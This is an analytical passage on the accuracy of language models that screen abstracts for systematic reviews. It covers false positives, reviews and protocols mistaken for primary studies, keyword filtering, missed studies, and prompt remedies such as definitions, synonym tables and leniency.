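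A model may accept a paper that mentions the topic only as motivation. For example, an abstract might give tight deadlines as the reason for developing a new tool but present no evidence about deadlines. In the review of time pressure, GPT-4.1 mini accepted several papers of this kind, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected them. This error accounted for nearly all the false positives in that review.

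In the review of generative AI, one model read educational settings into abstracts that did not mention them. A related mistake is to reverse the relationship between two topics. The reviews of AI in software testing were limited to papers that used AI to test software, but both models accepted several papers about testing AI systems, even though the criteria explicitly distinguished the two.

In the largest case, Gemini 2.5 Flash interpreted "software industry" so broadly that it covered almost any claim of relevance to industry. Two people had already judged all 445 papers relevant to a wider review of AI for generating tests, and one researcher wanted to pick out the industry studies to present to an industry audience. In the other reviews, a paper passed if either Gemini or GPT-4.1 mini approved it. The table compares that rule with the three-model rule that Mäntylä and colleagues adopted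 for this review instead.

| Rule | Accepted | Of the 33 chosen by the researcher | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two models accepts | 228 | 32 | 196 | 14% |
| All three models accept | 43 | 30 | 13 | 70% |

The number of correct papers under the first rule is derived from the reported kappa of 0.133, and the number under the second comes from the published error counts. The looser rule would have found two more correct papers but added 183 false positives. The criterion was also vague, and the same phrase led to both wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions. On the same task, another model classified a study at Volvo Trucks as outside the software industry, while the researcher counted any company that develops software.

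One of the medical reviews concerned surgical mesh to prevent hernias in people. Llama 3.1 accepted a study in rodents, reasoning that it "could potentially provide insights relevant to humans". Qwen 2.5 also accepted it and suggested that the full text might settle whether the findings applied to humans. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected it because rodents are not humans. The prompt told the models to give a paper the benefit of the doubt when information was missing, but to answer "False" when the abstract explicitly contradicted a criterion. Llama and Qwen gave this study the benefit of the doubt even though it was clearly ineligible and no information was missing.

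This example is a poor basis for ranking the models. Gemini's reasoning about the rodents was the most careful of the three, but across the hernia review Gemini accepted 99 ineligible papers, compared with 96 for Llama and 16 for Qwen.

### Is "hallucination" the right word?

"Hallucination" usually means something a model presents as fact without support from its source. Chauhan and colleagues use the word for interventions that the model "found" in loosely related descriptions. The word fits the messaging campaign in Panama and the default option in Utah, but it fits the rodent study much less well, where Llama and Qwen both stated correctly that the animals were rodents and then misapplied the rule.

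| Error | Did the model misstate the paper? | Would a required quotation reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail (messages in Panama) | Yes | Usually, as no sentence reports the messages |
| Keyword match (insulin software) | Not necessarily | Only to someone who considers the context |
| Motivation only (time pressure) | Sometimes, if it reports findings on the topic | Yes, if the quotation must describe a method or result |
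| Inferred context (education) | Yes | Yes, as no sentence gives the setting |
| Relaxed criterion (rodents) | No | Yes to a person, but not to a text-matching program |

The last column is a judgement based on the examples, not a measured result. The distinction has practical value because stricter instructions to stick to the text could reduce invented details, but would do little about a model that quotes the text accurately and misjudges what it means for eligibility.

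"Inferred context" is the hardest to classify. Human reviewers also infer things that an abstract leaves out, and according to Mäntylä and colleagues, they did so correctly in several cases where the models wrongly excluded a paper. The same inference can count as sensible or as a hallucination, depending on whether the full paper happens to support it.

### An audit that found no invented evidence

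Some evidence points the other way. *Bridging the computational-experimental gap* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to read 2,330 abstracts about existing drugs and Alzheimer's disease. The model classified the evidence in each abstract that the drug could help as positive, neutral or negative. The prompt restricted it to the text provided, so that it would not rely on what it had learned in training.

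Human experts then checked 50 randomly chosen classifications and agreed with 41. The model had not classified any of the negative or unrelated abstracts among the 50 as positive evidence. The restriction also seemed to work for memantine, a well-known Alzheimer's drug. The model often rated abstracts about memantine as neutral when they covered topics such as its chemical synthesis, although the drug had presumably appeared many times in the training data.

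The audit is weaker evidence than it appears, because positive classifications were rare. The published rates for each drug imply only about 84 in the whole set, or 3.6%, so a random sample of 50 would contain about two. Even if half of the positive classifications had been wrong, the sample would have included none of the wrong ones about 40% of the time. Checking all 84 abstracts would have shown how many were wrong, and would have taken an afternoon.

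Under the more permissive of two rules, one positive abstract was enough to flag a drug as potentially therapeutic. According to the same published rates, 8 of the 17 flagged drugs were flagged because of a single positive abstract.

The article is also inconsistent about the nine disagreements. In the results, all nine are cautious errors, where the model chose "neutral" and the experts saw weak positive evidence. But according to the discussion, the model sometimes labeled abstracts negative because the drug and the disease appeared together, even though the text stated no relationship between them. In those cases, the model also invented a finding from keywords, but one that counted against the drug.

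Still, GPT-4.1 had an advantage over Llama in the nudge study besides being more capable. It could answer "neutral" when an abstract mentioned the right things without establishing anything, whereas the nudge prompt offered only true or false, followed by fields to fill in. Having a middle category for loosely related text may partly explain the difference, but the two studies are too unlike each other to test that.

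### Quotations, near misses and the order of the answer

In an ordinary review, someone reads an accepted paper in full and can remove it. Chauhan and colleagues are instead building the papers accepted in their nudge study into Agile Nudge+, a platform that helps people design behavioural interventions. An invented "default" could then become part of the evidence for a recommendation. The researchers plan to have people check the output, which the error rate makes necessary.

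One remedy is to require a verbatim quotation for each claim, as *ReviewPilot* does for extracted data, so that a program can check it against the paper. The request has to be specific. A model asked for any sentence about nudges could quote the recommendation at the end of the Panama abstract, but if it had to quote a sentence describing what the researchers did to participants, it would find only that they recorded mask use. The design paper for the relationship programme would pass that test more easily because it describes the intervention at length. A second request, for a result from people who had used the programme, would be needed to expose the problem. None of the screening studies discussed here measured how many false positives such a requirement removes.

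Mäntylä and colleagues recommend defining the key terms in the criteria and listing near misses, which are papers that look eligible but aren't. For the time-pressure review, such a list might include papers that mention deadlines only as motivation. They say their recommendations still need testing, and some of their own cases suggest that models may not apply a written exclusion. The models accepted papers on testing AI, and one on hardware testing, although the criteria ruled out both. The nudge prompt likewise excluded policy studies and papers without an intervention applied to participants.

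Worked examples might do better than rules alone. The article on the nudge study describes examples in the prompt that separate nudges from health education and policy changes, but the published prompt contains none, so we can't judge their effect. Zou and colleagues did use examples, along with explicit criteria and emphasis on the important points, and revised their prompts using 100 abstracts per review. The final prompts rejected 96% and 99% of ineligible records. These results are good, but there is no score for a plain prompt on the same records, and the final test sets apparently included the abstracts used for the revisions.

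Changing the output format would take almost no effort. The template could begin with what the researchers did and to whom, allow "none" as an answer, and put the verdict at the end. The rule that confirms any paper with completed fields could be removed. Chauhan and colleagues already have 197 labelled papers they could use to compare the old format with a new one. Llama wrongly accepted 37 of the 111 papers that had no nudge, so even a sample of that size would show a large improvement.

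A short trial run can catch the worst cases before the full screening. In the software industry task, the two-model rule accepted 51% of the papers, while the researcher accepted 7%. In a random sample of 50, the rule would have accepted about 26 papers and the researcher about 4, and reading a few of the models' reasons would have shown how Gemini interpreted the phrase.

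## Mistaking reviews and protocols for primary studies

One of the four false positives that Chauhan and colleagues describe is *Can nudge-interventions address health service overuse and underuse? Protocol for a systematic review*. A review protocol is a plan for finding and judging studies, written before the review is done, and it contains no experiment. Llama 3.1 8B accepted this one as a nudge study, although its title identifies it as a protocol and both the main prompt and the checking prompt excluded reviews.

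### Right about the topic, wrong about the document

Most of what the model wrote fairly describes the review's subject, but the model mistakes that subject for work done in the review itself.

| The model's reasoning | As a description of the topic | As a description of the document |
|---|---|---|
| Nudges aimed at health professionals reduce overuse and underuse of services | Fair | Wrong: the authors planned to look for studies of such nudges |
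| The interventions are voluntary and change how people meet a choice | Fair | Wrong: the paper applies no intervention to anyone |
| The nudge types include default, framing, salience, norms and commitment | Fair | These are types that the reviewed studies might have used |
| The target behaviours include better antibiotic prescribing and fewer unnecessary knee replacements | Fair | These are behaviours that the reviewed studies might have tried to change |

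The model listed nine target behaviours, from cancer screening to exercise prescriptions. Few trials target that many at once, so the length of the list was a sign that the paper was a review.

Chauhan and colleagues say that the model fabricated its reasoning to match a wrong label. That seems too strong for the list of behaviours, which is so specific to health services that it probably came from the paper. The claim better fits the model's statement that the nudges work "by targeting subconscious routines and biases". The model used the same phrase about the mask study in Panama, which tested no nudge. The phrase isn't in either published prompt, so the model may have learned it in training as a general definition of nudging.

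The wording of the exclusion may have contributed, since the main prompt rules out a review or theoretical discussion "without an actual intervention". It doesn't mention protocols, and a review of nudges does discuss actual interventions, though other people carried them out. Another criterion, which requires a specific intervention applied to participants, should still have excluded the paper. In the published excerpt, the model goes through several inclusion criteria but doesn't address what kind of document the paper is.

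### Why a review looks like a good match

Chauhan and colleagues blame these errors on the "structured and concept-rich format" of reviews. A trial's abstract may name only the nudge it tested, such as a text-message reminder, while a review's abstract can name half a dozen, along with the biases they exploit and the behaviours they target. A model that mainly looks for matches with the criteria will therefore find more in the review. But only a single word, such as "protocol", may show the document's type.

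The rest of the system also favors topic over document type. Four of the six fields in the model's output are about the topic, and none records the document type. The keyword filter's bonus for nudge terms probably also let through a disproportionate number of reviews about nudging.

The model could recognise a review in at least one case, since it identified the article on the sense of smell as a review when rejecting it. That article had nothing to do with nudges, so nothing about its topic favoured including it. The contrast fits the explanation, but two papers are too few to establish it, and Chauhan and colleagues neither tested it nor counted the reviews among their false positives.

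The closest experiment used a trained classifier instead of a prompted model. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that assigns 61 labels for publication type and study design. They replaced the diseases, drugs and other topical terms in 33,205 test articles with others of the same kind, such as bladder cancer for colorectal cancer. They also randomly deleted, inserted or swapped words. None of these edits should have changed an article's design, but the classifier missed 25% of the labels it had previously got right.

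When Ming and colleagues hid the topical terms in half of the training articles, the loss fell to 21%. This suggests the classifier had relied partly on the topic to classify the design. But the random edits may explain some of the loss, because they could remove a word such as "randomised".

The experiment supports the general idea better than it supports the explanation for reviews. Changing the topic mostly made the classifier miss designs. Recall fell from 0.66 to 0.51, while precision fell only from 0.68 to 0.65. The error with the nudge protocol is the opposite, because the model reports a study that the paper doesn't contain. A direct test would give a language model reviews and trials of the same nudges and vary how many nudges each abstract names.

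People make a similar mistake. In *Issues regarding the Indexing of Publication Types and Study Designs*, Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues (2026) say that indexers often give a PubMed article the label for a study design that it only discusses, even though the US National Library of Medicine has separate labels for articles that discuss randomised trials and articles that report one. They had earlier found that 46.7% of the articles labelled as adaptive trials, whose rules allow changes while the trial is running, did not have that design. Some reported only one part of a larger adaptive trial.

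### Doctoral papers and emulated trials

Models can also miss document types unrelated to reviews. The review of women in open source excluded papers from doctoral symposia, where students present research that is often unfinished. Mäntylä and colleagues report that people recognized these papers from subtle signs in the abstracts, while the models included them. They don't say how many papers the models wrongly included. Their table has no false positives of this kind for that review but two for the review of generative AI in education, so either the text or the table may name the wrong review.

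The prompt gave the models only each paper's title and abstract. The name of the conference track would often have shown whether a paper was a primary study, and including it would have added only a few words to the prompt.

Looareesuwan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 sometimes made the opposite error and rejected studies with the right design. These were emulated trials, which use routine patient data to imitate a randomised trial. An abstract may describe such a study without the word "emulated" and mention propensity scores instead. These scores estimate each patient's chance of receiving a treatment so that researchers can compare similar patients.

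This did not happen often. Across the two reviews of emulated trials, Llama missed 3 of 74 eligible papers when screening titles and abstracts, and 3 when screening full texts. Unclear comparators may explain some of these six misses.

### When study design is the only question

Models do better when they only have to judge a study's design. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o-mini with Cochrane's standard search filter for randomised trials. The filter matches words such as "randomised" and is deliberately broad, so it lets through many irrelevant records. The test used 6,377 PubMed records about diabetes from September 2024. Two people had identified 210 of them as primary reports of randomised trials, a category that excluded protocols, reviews and secondary analyses.

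| Method | Records kept | Trials found, of 210 | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane filter | 2,197 | 209 | 1,988 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,080 | 210 | 870 | 19% |

The filter missed one trial, whose report used only the abbreviation "RCT". GPT-4o-mini found every trial and halved the number of records left to read, at a cost of about $3. Still, four out of five records it kept were not primary reports of trials. The article doesn't break down the 870 false positives by document type, so they could include many protocols and reviews or very few.

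In *Artificial intelligence for the science of evidence synthesis*, Ruan, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about 1,000 retracted papers, half of them randomised trials. They tested four language models and RobotSearch, an older classifier built to recognise trials. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Tool | Trials missed, of 500 | Other papers accepted, of 500 |
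|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 39 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 | 55 | 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 65 | 19 |
| RobotSearch | 32 | 111 |

These models accepted far fewer wrong papers than GPT-4o-mini did, but they missed 8 to 13% of the trials. The instructions and labels probably explain part of the difference. Ruan and colleagues told the models to answer "no" if the information was insufficient, and took their labels from the full texts. A trial whose abstract didn't mention randomisation would therefore count as a miss. In the diabetes study, the human reviewers worked from abstracts and kept any that were compatible with a trial.

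The even split also makes precision look higher than it would be in a real search. At ChatGPT's error rates, the diabetes records would yield about 194 trials and 197 false positives, a precision of about 50%.

Neither study reports results for reviews or protocols as separate categories. Some older classifiers do have a category for reviews. *Using neural networks to support high-quality evidence mapping* describes one that sorted abstracts into studies, systematic reviews, and a mixed class of other reviews and remaining papers. It found 98% of the studies but only 53% of the systematic reviews and 5% of the mixed class. About one in seven of the papers it labelled as studies belonged in one of the other classes. It was trained on few reviews, which is probably less of a problem for a language model already trained on a great many.

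### Filtering on database tags first

If models overlook document type, a program can remove reviews before screening by filtering on PubMed's publication-type tags, such as "Systematic Review" and "Randomized Controlled Trial". This filter is easy to apply, but it misses many reviews.

Navarro-Ruan and Haynes (2022) compared the National Library of Medicine's systematic review tag with a broad search filter, using records from the first half of 2020. About 91% of the 9,307 tagged articles were systematic reviews. But the broad filter found 253,613 articles without the tag, and 4 of the 50 they checked were systematic reviews. That implies about 20,000 untagged reviews, which would mean that only about three in ten systematic reviews had the tag. Because the sample was so small, the true number of untagged reviews could be from about 5,000 to 48,000.

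Tagging has changed since then. In 2018, the tags typically arrived 250 days after publication, according to *Machine learning for identifying Randomized Controlled Trials*. By 2025, automation had cut the delay to about one business day, according to the UBC Wiki. *MTIX* (2024), the National Library of Medicine's announcement of its current indexing program, gives an F1 score of 88% for publication types, up from 67% for the previous program. The score measures agreement with earlier human indexing, so matching an indexer's mistake counts as correct. People still check about a third of the automatically indexed records, with particular attention to types such as systematic reviews.

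Filtering out systematic reviews might not have removed the nudge protocol, even if every review had been tagged correctly. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) sorts papers by 20 PubMed tags, including one for protocols of clinical trials but none for protocols of reviews. *Comparative analysis of Cochrane and non-Cochrane reviews over three decades* found some protocols that PubMed had tagged as systematic reviews. A filter could therefore have removed the nudge protocol only if PubMed had tagged it incorrectly.

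Using tags to remove reviews is much safer than using them to select trials, provided that the filter keeps any paper that also has a tag for a primary study. A review that lacks its tag still goes on to the model, as it would have without the filter, but a filter that keeps only tagged trials discards every trial that lacks its tag. Smalheiser and colleagues estimate that human indexers missed about 3% of randomised trials, but *Bat4RCT* cites research suggesting that 15% of papers related to such trials lack the tag. Either figure would be a large loss for a step that is meant to save reading.

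Outside medicine, the tags may be less useful. Semantic Scholar, a search engine covering many fields, also tags reviews. In *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, Smyth and Cunningham (2025) judged these tags too unreliable to use alone. They counted a paper as a review only if it had the tag and also either contained a telltale phrase in its title or abstract or appeared in a reviews-only journal.

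Automatic taggers can fill some of the gaps. The classifier that Ming and colleagues started from had an F1 of 0.67 against PubMed's labels on unaltered articles. This probably understates its accuracy, because some of those labels are wrong. In *Study Design Indexing in Transition*, Das, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had people check articles on which a similar tagger confidently disagreed with PubMed. For case reports, case-control studies and cross-sectional studies, the tagger was right 86 to 100% of the time when it added a label and at least 79% of the time when it rejected one.

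Cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, were the exception, and the tagger and PubMed both made frequent errors on them. This is a problem for reviews of emulated trials, since many of those trials are cohort studies. Das and colleagues checked only the most confident disagreements, and their four designs did not include reviews or protocols.

A tagger's probability score can be more useful than a yes-or-no label. The University of Illinois Chicago's *Transformer-Based Multi-Label Publication Type Prediction Download* gives each article a probability between 0 and 1 for each of 50 types. A team could set aside only the articles that are almost certainly reviews and leave the doubtful ones for the language model to screen.

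### A separate question about document type

A team can also ask the language model about document type in a separate call before asking about the topic. The diabetes study is the best evidence that this could work, because GPT-4o-mini kept all 210 trials while rejecting 86% of the other records. The retracted papers show that a separate step that rejects unclear abstracts could lose a tenth of the trials before the model has considered anything else. Neither study tested this step with a topic screen after it.

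The order of the criteria may matter too. In the medical reviews, Looareesuwan and colleagues had their models judge population, intervention and outcome before study design, so a model had already written "True" three times when it reached the design. Putting the design first would avoid that, but they did not compare the two orders.

The model should have more options than "include" and "exclude", because reviewers often want to keep relevant reviews aside, since the reference lists in those reviews can lead to studies the search missed. A model could sort papers into primary studies, reviews, protocols and unclear cases, and only the primary studies and unclear cases would go on to normal screening. The nudge protocol would then prompt someone to look for the finished review, which should list studies of the kind the database needs.

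Trial protocols deserve similar treatment. Smalheiser and colleagues point out that evidence reviews are concerned with studies, and that one study can produce several articles. A protocol has no results to extract, but it shows that a trial was planned, which gives reviewers a reason to search for the trial's results.

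## Missing studies that use unusual terms

Filtering can remove an eligible study before the language model screens it. In the nudge study, a keyword search and a scoring formula removed 99% of PubMed, and the published error rates don't include any eligible studies lost at that stage. The studies most at risk were those that tested a nudge without using behavioural science terms.

### How the filter scored a paper

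Chauhan and colleagues wanted to improve on keyword searches, which they say miss valid nudges "described in contextually different terms", but their own first two steps also match words. The first step kept the 5.5% of articles that matched a set of common phrases, such as "nudge theory" and "behavioral interventions". The second step used the scoring formula, which starts with an article's similarity to a longer keyword list, adds 0.1 for each nudge term (up to a total of 0.3), and passes any article that reaches 0.12.

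The similarity part is a standard calculation:

similarity = (d · q) / (|d| × |q|)

Here d and q represent the article and the keyword list as long rows of numbers, with one number for every word or short phrase. A number is higher if the word or phrase is frequent in that text and rare in others. To get d · q, the program multiplies the two rows position by position and adds up the results, so a word that occurs in only one of the texts adds nothing. Dividing by the lengths of the rows, |d| and |q|, stops long articles from scoring highly just because they are long. Chauhan and colleagues describe this step as capturing "semantic relevance", but the calculation uses no information about meaning, so "text message" and "reminder" count as no more alike than "kidney" and "reminder".

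Three invented articles show what the bonus does. The similarities are made up too.

| Article | Listed nudge terms | Similarity | Bonus | Score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive spirometers and decision making after lung surgery | 2 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Appointment letters that mention a social norm | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Text messages before a flu clinic | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | No |

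An incentive spirometer is a device that patients breathe through after an operation. It has nothing to do with nudging, but "incentive" and "decision making" are both on the published list of nudge keywords. If the bonus counts the terms on that list, as seems likely, this article passes even with a similarity of zero. The cap of 0.3 doesn't affect which articles pass, because two terms are already enough. The list also includes "anchor", which surgeons use for a small device that fixes tendon to bone.

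The flu trial does test a nudge, but it fails the screen. Its similarity score of 0.09 may even be too high, because the invented abstract about flu reminders contains none of the words on the nudge list or the list of research terms ("randomly assigned" doesn't match "randomized"). The score would therefore depend on the wording of the title and introduction.

Chauhan and colleagues chose the size of the bonus by trial and error on 100 articles sampled from PubMed. They report that a larger bonus lost articles that described nudges implicitly. But a larger bonus can't remove any article if the threshold is fixed, so they must have also moved the threshold or kept only the top of the ranking. The sample was also too small to measure losses. If PubMed contains about 5,200 nudge studies, as the expert's labels suggest for the accepted papers, a random sample of 100 articles would contain an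 average of 0.06 nudge studies. Even if PubMed contained ten times as many, the average would be below one.

A better test would take nudge trials that published reviews have already identified, run them through the filter and count how many pass, which would require no labeling.

### Three rejected papers and their labels

Chauhan and colleagues also describe four papers that their expert had labelled as nudge studies but that a model rejected after reading them in full. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected two and Llama 3.1 8B rejected the other two. All four count as false negatives in the published scores, but it's doubtful that they are all model errors.

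*Competitive gamification in crowdsourcing-based contextual-aware recommender systems* (Lin and Ding, 2023) studied a restaurant recommender that relied on information from its users during the COVID-19 pandemic. Competition encouraged the users to contribute. The prompt that checks the first verdict requires an intervention to target individual behaviour change, "such as" better sleep, less smoking or drinking, healthier eating, better mental health or a healthier lifestyle. Gemini compared crowdsourcing with these examples, found no match and marked the paper as failing the criterion.

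On a literal reading, that is a mistake, because "such as" introduces examples. But every example concerns health, and the database is meant to support healthcare decisions. A careful human could therefore conclude that eligible behaviours had to concern health, although the expert evidently didn't. One more sentence in the prompt would have made the intended meaning clear.

The case against the label is stronger for the Nigerian paper. *Understanding rural women's preferences for telephone call engagement* (Umar, Hill and colleagues, 2023) asked 460 women who had recently given birth at a health facility to choose between hypothetical phone calls from health workers. The women preferred female callers, calls under 15 minutes and advance notice. An offer of phone credit worth half a dollar also affected their choices.

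The label has some support, because the experiment ran alongside a project in which health workers phoned the women, and advance notice can change how people respond. But the results are about stated preferences. Umar and colleagues didn't test whether any of these features changed what women did, and the criteria exclude papers without a specific intervention applied to participants. They also exclude financial incentives, which would rule out the phone credit. Llama rejected the paper mainly because it was about understanding preferences and not shaping behaviour, which is a fair description. Chauhan and colleagues blame unconventional terminology, but with more conventional terms the study would still have been a preference survey and not a test of a nudge.

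*Developing and pre-testing a decision board to facilitate informed choice* (Milne, Gafni and colleagues, 2009) tested a board that shows the risks of vaginal birth and caesarean section side by side. Forty women who were not pregnant and had never given birth said which they would choose, before and after reading it. Two undecided women settled on vaginal birth, and nobody else changed their choice.

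There is some support for the label, since the way a board presents risks can influence a decision, and framing is on the study's list of nudge types. However, the main prompt requires an intervention to change how people meet a choice "rather than simply informing or educating". Milne and colleagues wanted to inform women with as little bias as possible, and an obstetrician checked the board for bias towards one option. Llama was probably right to reject the paper under the written criteria.

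Its reasoning was poor, though. Llama classed the board as working through subconscious processes because it presented the risks clearly. It then rejected the paper for being about policy, although the board is a tool for a conversation between one woman and her doctor. Chauhan and colleagues attribute the miss to the nudge being part of a broader clinical programme, but Milne and colleagues tested the board by itself, in individual interviews.

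The expert may have consistently applied a broader rule than the written one the models received. Chauhan and colleagues also present a decision aid for men with prostate cancer as a nudge study, so perhaps the expert counted anything that changes how a choice is presented, which is a workable definition.

These disputes could affect the scores. Llama missed 42 of 86 labelled nudges when it read full texts, a recall of 51%. If half of those 42 papers were not nudges under the written criteria, its recall would be 68%. We can't estimate the real proportion from a few hand-picked examples, but someone could find it by rechecking the 42 papers.

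### A nudge inside a larger programme

The remaining paper is the hardest to judge. In *Efficacy and Moderation of Mobile App–Based Programs*, Mak, Tong and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 2,161 adults in Hong Kong to app-based training in mindfulness, self-compassion or cognitive behavioural techniques. Each programme had 28 daily sessions of 10 to 15 minutes. The app also sent daily tips, awarded stickers that users could share on Facebook, and let them set an alarm for practice.

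The expert labelled the paper a nudge study because of its digital salience and priming. Gemini mentioned the "digital prompts" but rejected the paper because the core of the programme was conscious learning. The criteria partly support Gemini, since the checking prompt requires a nudge to work through automatic, subconscious processes. But the same prompt lists reminders as a type of nudge, and a practice alarm is a reminder, so Gemini was wrong to say that no recognised type applied. Gemini also wrongly described the programmes as established psychological treatments in a clinical context. The participants came from the general public, and Mak and colleagues told them the app was not equivalent to psychological treatment.

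Part of the difficulty is that the alarm takes up only a few words in the methods, while most of the article is about the training. If a model is prompted for one verdict on "the intervention", it will naturally judge the programme by its main content. Gemini detected the prompts in the app but rated them as not important enough.

The trial's design creates a second difficulty because all three groups had stickers, an alarm and daily tips, although the content of the tips matched each group's training. Comparing the groups therefore can't show whether these nudges work. Whether the trial belongs in the database depends on what the database is for. Someone collecting ideas for apps might want it, but someone looking for proof that reminders improve mental health shouldn't use it. The checking prompt requires "evidence from actual implementation or experiment" without specifying whether the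 evidence has to be about the nudge itself.

A prompt could ask the model to list every component of a programme, judge whether each one is a nudge, and then report whether the study measured that component's effect. None of the screening studies discussed here tested this approach. It would probably find more nudges, but also produce more false positives, because most health programmes include a reminder.

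### Narrow readings, thin abstracts and missing knowledge

The misses in the software engineering and medical reviews are easier to explain. They have at least three causes, which need different remedies.

Sometimes a model interprets the paper correctly but applies a term in the criteria more narrowly than the reviewers intended. In the review of time pressure, Mäntylä and colleagues found that one model didn't count security audits, user interface design or effort estimation as software development tasks. The model that placed Volvo Trucks outside the software industry made the same kind of mistake. This was understandable, since Volvo sells trucks. The researcher meant "software industry" in a broader sense that the criterion didn't state, and reading more of the paper wouldn't have revealed it.

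In other cases, the abstract leaves out the word that the model is looking for. One abstract on estimating software effort never mentioned expert judgement, the topic of the review. The human reviewers kept the paper in case it was relevant, but the model excluded it. In the review of women in open source, models rejected papers about people disengaging from projects because the abstracts didn't use words such as "participation" or "contribution". (One could also call this a narrow reading, as leaving a project obviously has to do with participation. The categories overlap.)

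*Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* found that GPT-4o struggled most with very short abstracts, and that fewer than 20 words gave it too little context. The article recommends sending such records to a person. Records with no abstract are also common. Huotala and colleagues could not retrieve an abstract for 5,418 papers, or 13.6% of those they had collected, and removed them from their benchmark. Removing them makes sense for a test of abstract screening, but a real review has to deal with those papers, and the benchmark scores don't show how well a model would.

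Zou and colleagues likewise report that GPT-4o mostly missed papers whose abstracts didn't clearly describe complicated methods or patient groups. But their published rates imply that it missed only four papers across the two liver reviews, which is too few to establish a pattern.

The third cause is that models lack knowledge of the subject. Looareesuwan and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 failed to recognise percutaneous coronary intervention as a valid intervention for patients with diseased arteries. In this procedure, doctors open a narrowed heart artery from the inside, usually with a balloon and a stent. Cardiologists do this every day, so a paper about it has no reason to explain that it is a treatment. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a similar problem when patients were taking osteoporosis drugs but the paper didn't state their diagnosis, which a doctor would infer from the drugs.

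Gemini also rejected studies of people over 70 when the criterion was adults aged 18 or older. The model failed to apply a simple rule that requires no medical knowledge, so a glossary wouldn't help.

A model with more domain knowledge doesn't necessarily miss fewer eligible papers. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* summarises a study by Matsui and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 excluded medical papers because it lacked domain knowledge, while GPT-4 misinterpreted the criteria. GPT-4 had lower recall than GPT-3.5 in both reviews (81% against 90% in one, and 88% against 96% in the other). GPT-4 was also much better at rejecting ineligible papers, so GPT-3.5's higher recall came partly from accepting more papers overall.

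Reviewers can often identify the cause if the model has to state which parts of the abstract relate to each criterion, as it did in the medical reviews. If the model finds nothing, the abstract may have left the information out. If it finds the right passage and still answers "no", the cause is more likely a narrow reading or missing knowledge.

### Definitions, synonym tables and the benefit of the doubt

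The table shows which remedy should help with which cause. It follows from how each remedy works, as no study has compared all three.

| Cause of the miss | Definition with boundary cases | Synonym table | Exclude only on explicit contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term read too narrowly | Likely to help | Sometimes | Unlikely, as the model sees a contradiction |
| Key word missing from the abstract | Unlikely | Only if the abstract uses a listed synonym | Likely to help |
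| Equivalent concept not recognised | Only if the definition names it | Likely to help | Only if the model treats the match as unclear |

A definition with boundary cases defines a term and specifies how to classify doubtful examples. For the industry review, the definition might be "any company that develops software, including manufacturers such as Volvo Trucks". For the nudge study, it would have to specify whether decision aids count, whether the behaviour must concern health, and how to classify a reminder inside a larger programme. It's hard to think of all such cases in advance. Mäntylä and colleagues suggest running several models and reading the papers on which they disagree, which can also reveal cases like the Volvo one.

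The evidence for better definitions is modest so far. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled* tested refined criteria on a sample of the software engineering benchmark and found only a slight improvement in recall. This test may underestimate the benefit, because the human decisions in the benchmark come from published reviews, and anyone who rewrites the criteria of an old review may have to guess what its authors meant. A team that defines its own terms before screening doesn't have to guess. But rewording won't help with criteria that, as the study notes, are impossible to judge from a title and abstract.

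Newer models haven't removed the need for such work either. In the same study, eight newer models were barely better than seven older ones. Their Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.365, compared with 0.347 for the older ones.

A synonym table lists the names a model should treat as equivalent. An entry for percutaneous coronary intervention could include "PCI", "angioplasty" and "coronary stenting", with a note that all count as eligible interventions. Looareesuwan and colleagues recommend adding clinical synonym tables to prompts but didn't test them. The closest evidence comes from *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, which observed that adding specific terms for the population, intervention and other parts of the criteria made GPT-4o's answers more accurate and stable.

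Synonym tables should work better for medicine than for research on nudging. Medical thesauruses already list the alternative names of most procedures and drugs, whereas people who design a reminder letter can call it anything they like. Synonyms would also have helped the filter in the nudge study, where "text message" or "reminder letter" could have let through a trial that never used the word "nudge". The model would then have had more irrelevant papers to read.

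The best results come from Looareesuwan and colleagues, who screened titles and abstracts with the rule to exclude only on explicit contradiction. Gemini missed only 2 of the 181 eligible papers, and Llama missed 5. The study doesn't report separate scores for a prompt without this rule, so we can't tell how much the rule helped.

Qwen had the same rule and missed 33. The failure to recognise the heart procedure suggests one reason. A model that doesn't know the procedure is a valid intervention may wrongly see a contradiction and, following the rule, exclude the paper.

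Leniency also means more reading. With Gemini, reviewers would have had to read between 2 and 17 papers for each eligible one, depending on the review. *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics*, a review of treatments for brittle bone disease, had GPT-4o keep every study it marked "yes" or "maybe". The model kept all 13 studies that the human reviewers finally selected, along with 96 others. The extra reading is worthwhile for a rare disease, where missing one trial can change the conclusion. With only 13 studies, though, the model's true recall could be as low as 75%. The same article cites tests by Dennstädt and colleagues in which lenient thresholds gave several open models a recall of at least 95%, but the models often rejected fewer than 30% of the ineligible papers, which saves very little work.

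Reviewers can compare several levels of leniency before choosing one. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* describes a series of prompts that range from no bias towards inclusion through "mild", "moderate" and "heavy" to "extreme" bias. The researchers compared these prompts on 800 records. A review team could run the same comparison on a small labelled sample and pick the strictest prompt that still finds enough of the eligible papers.

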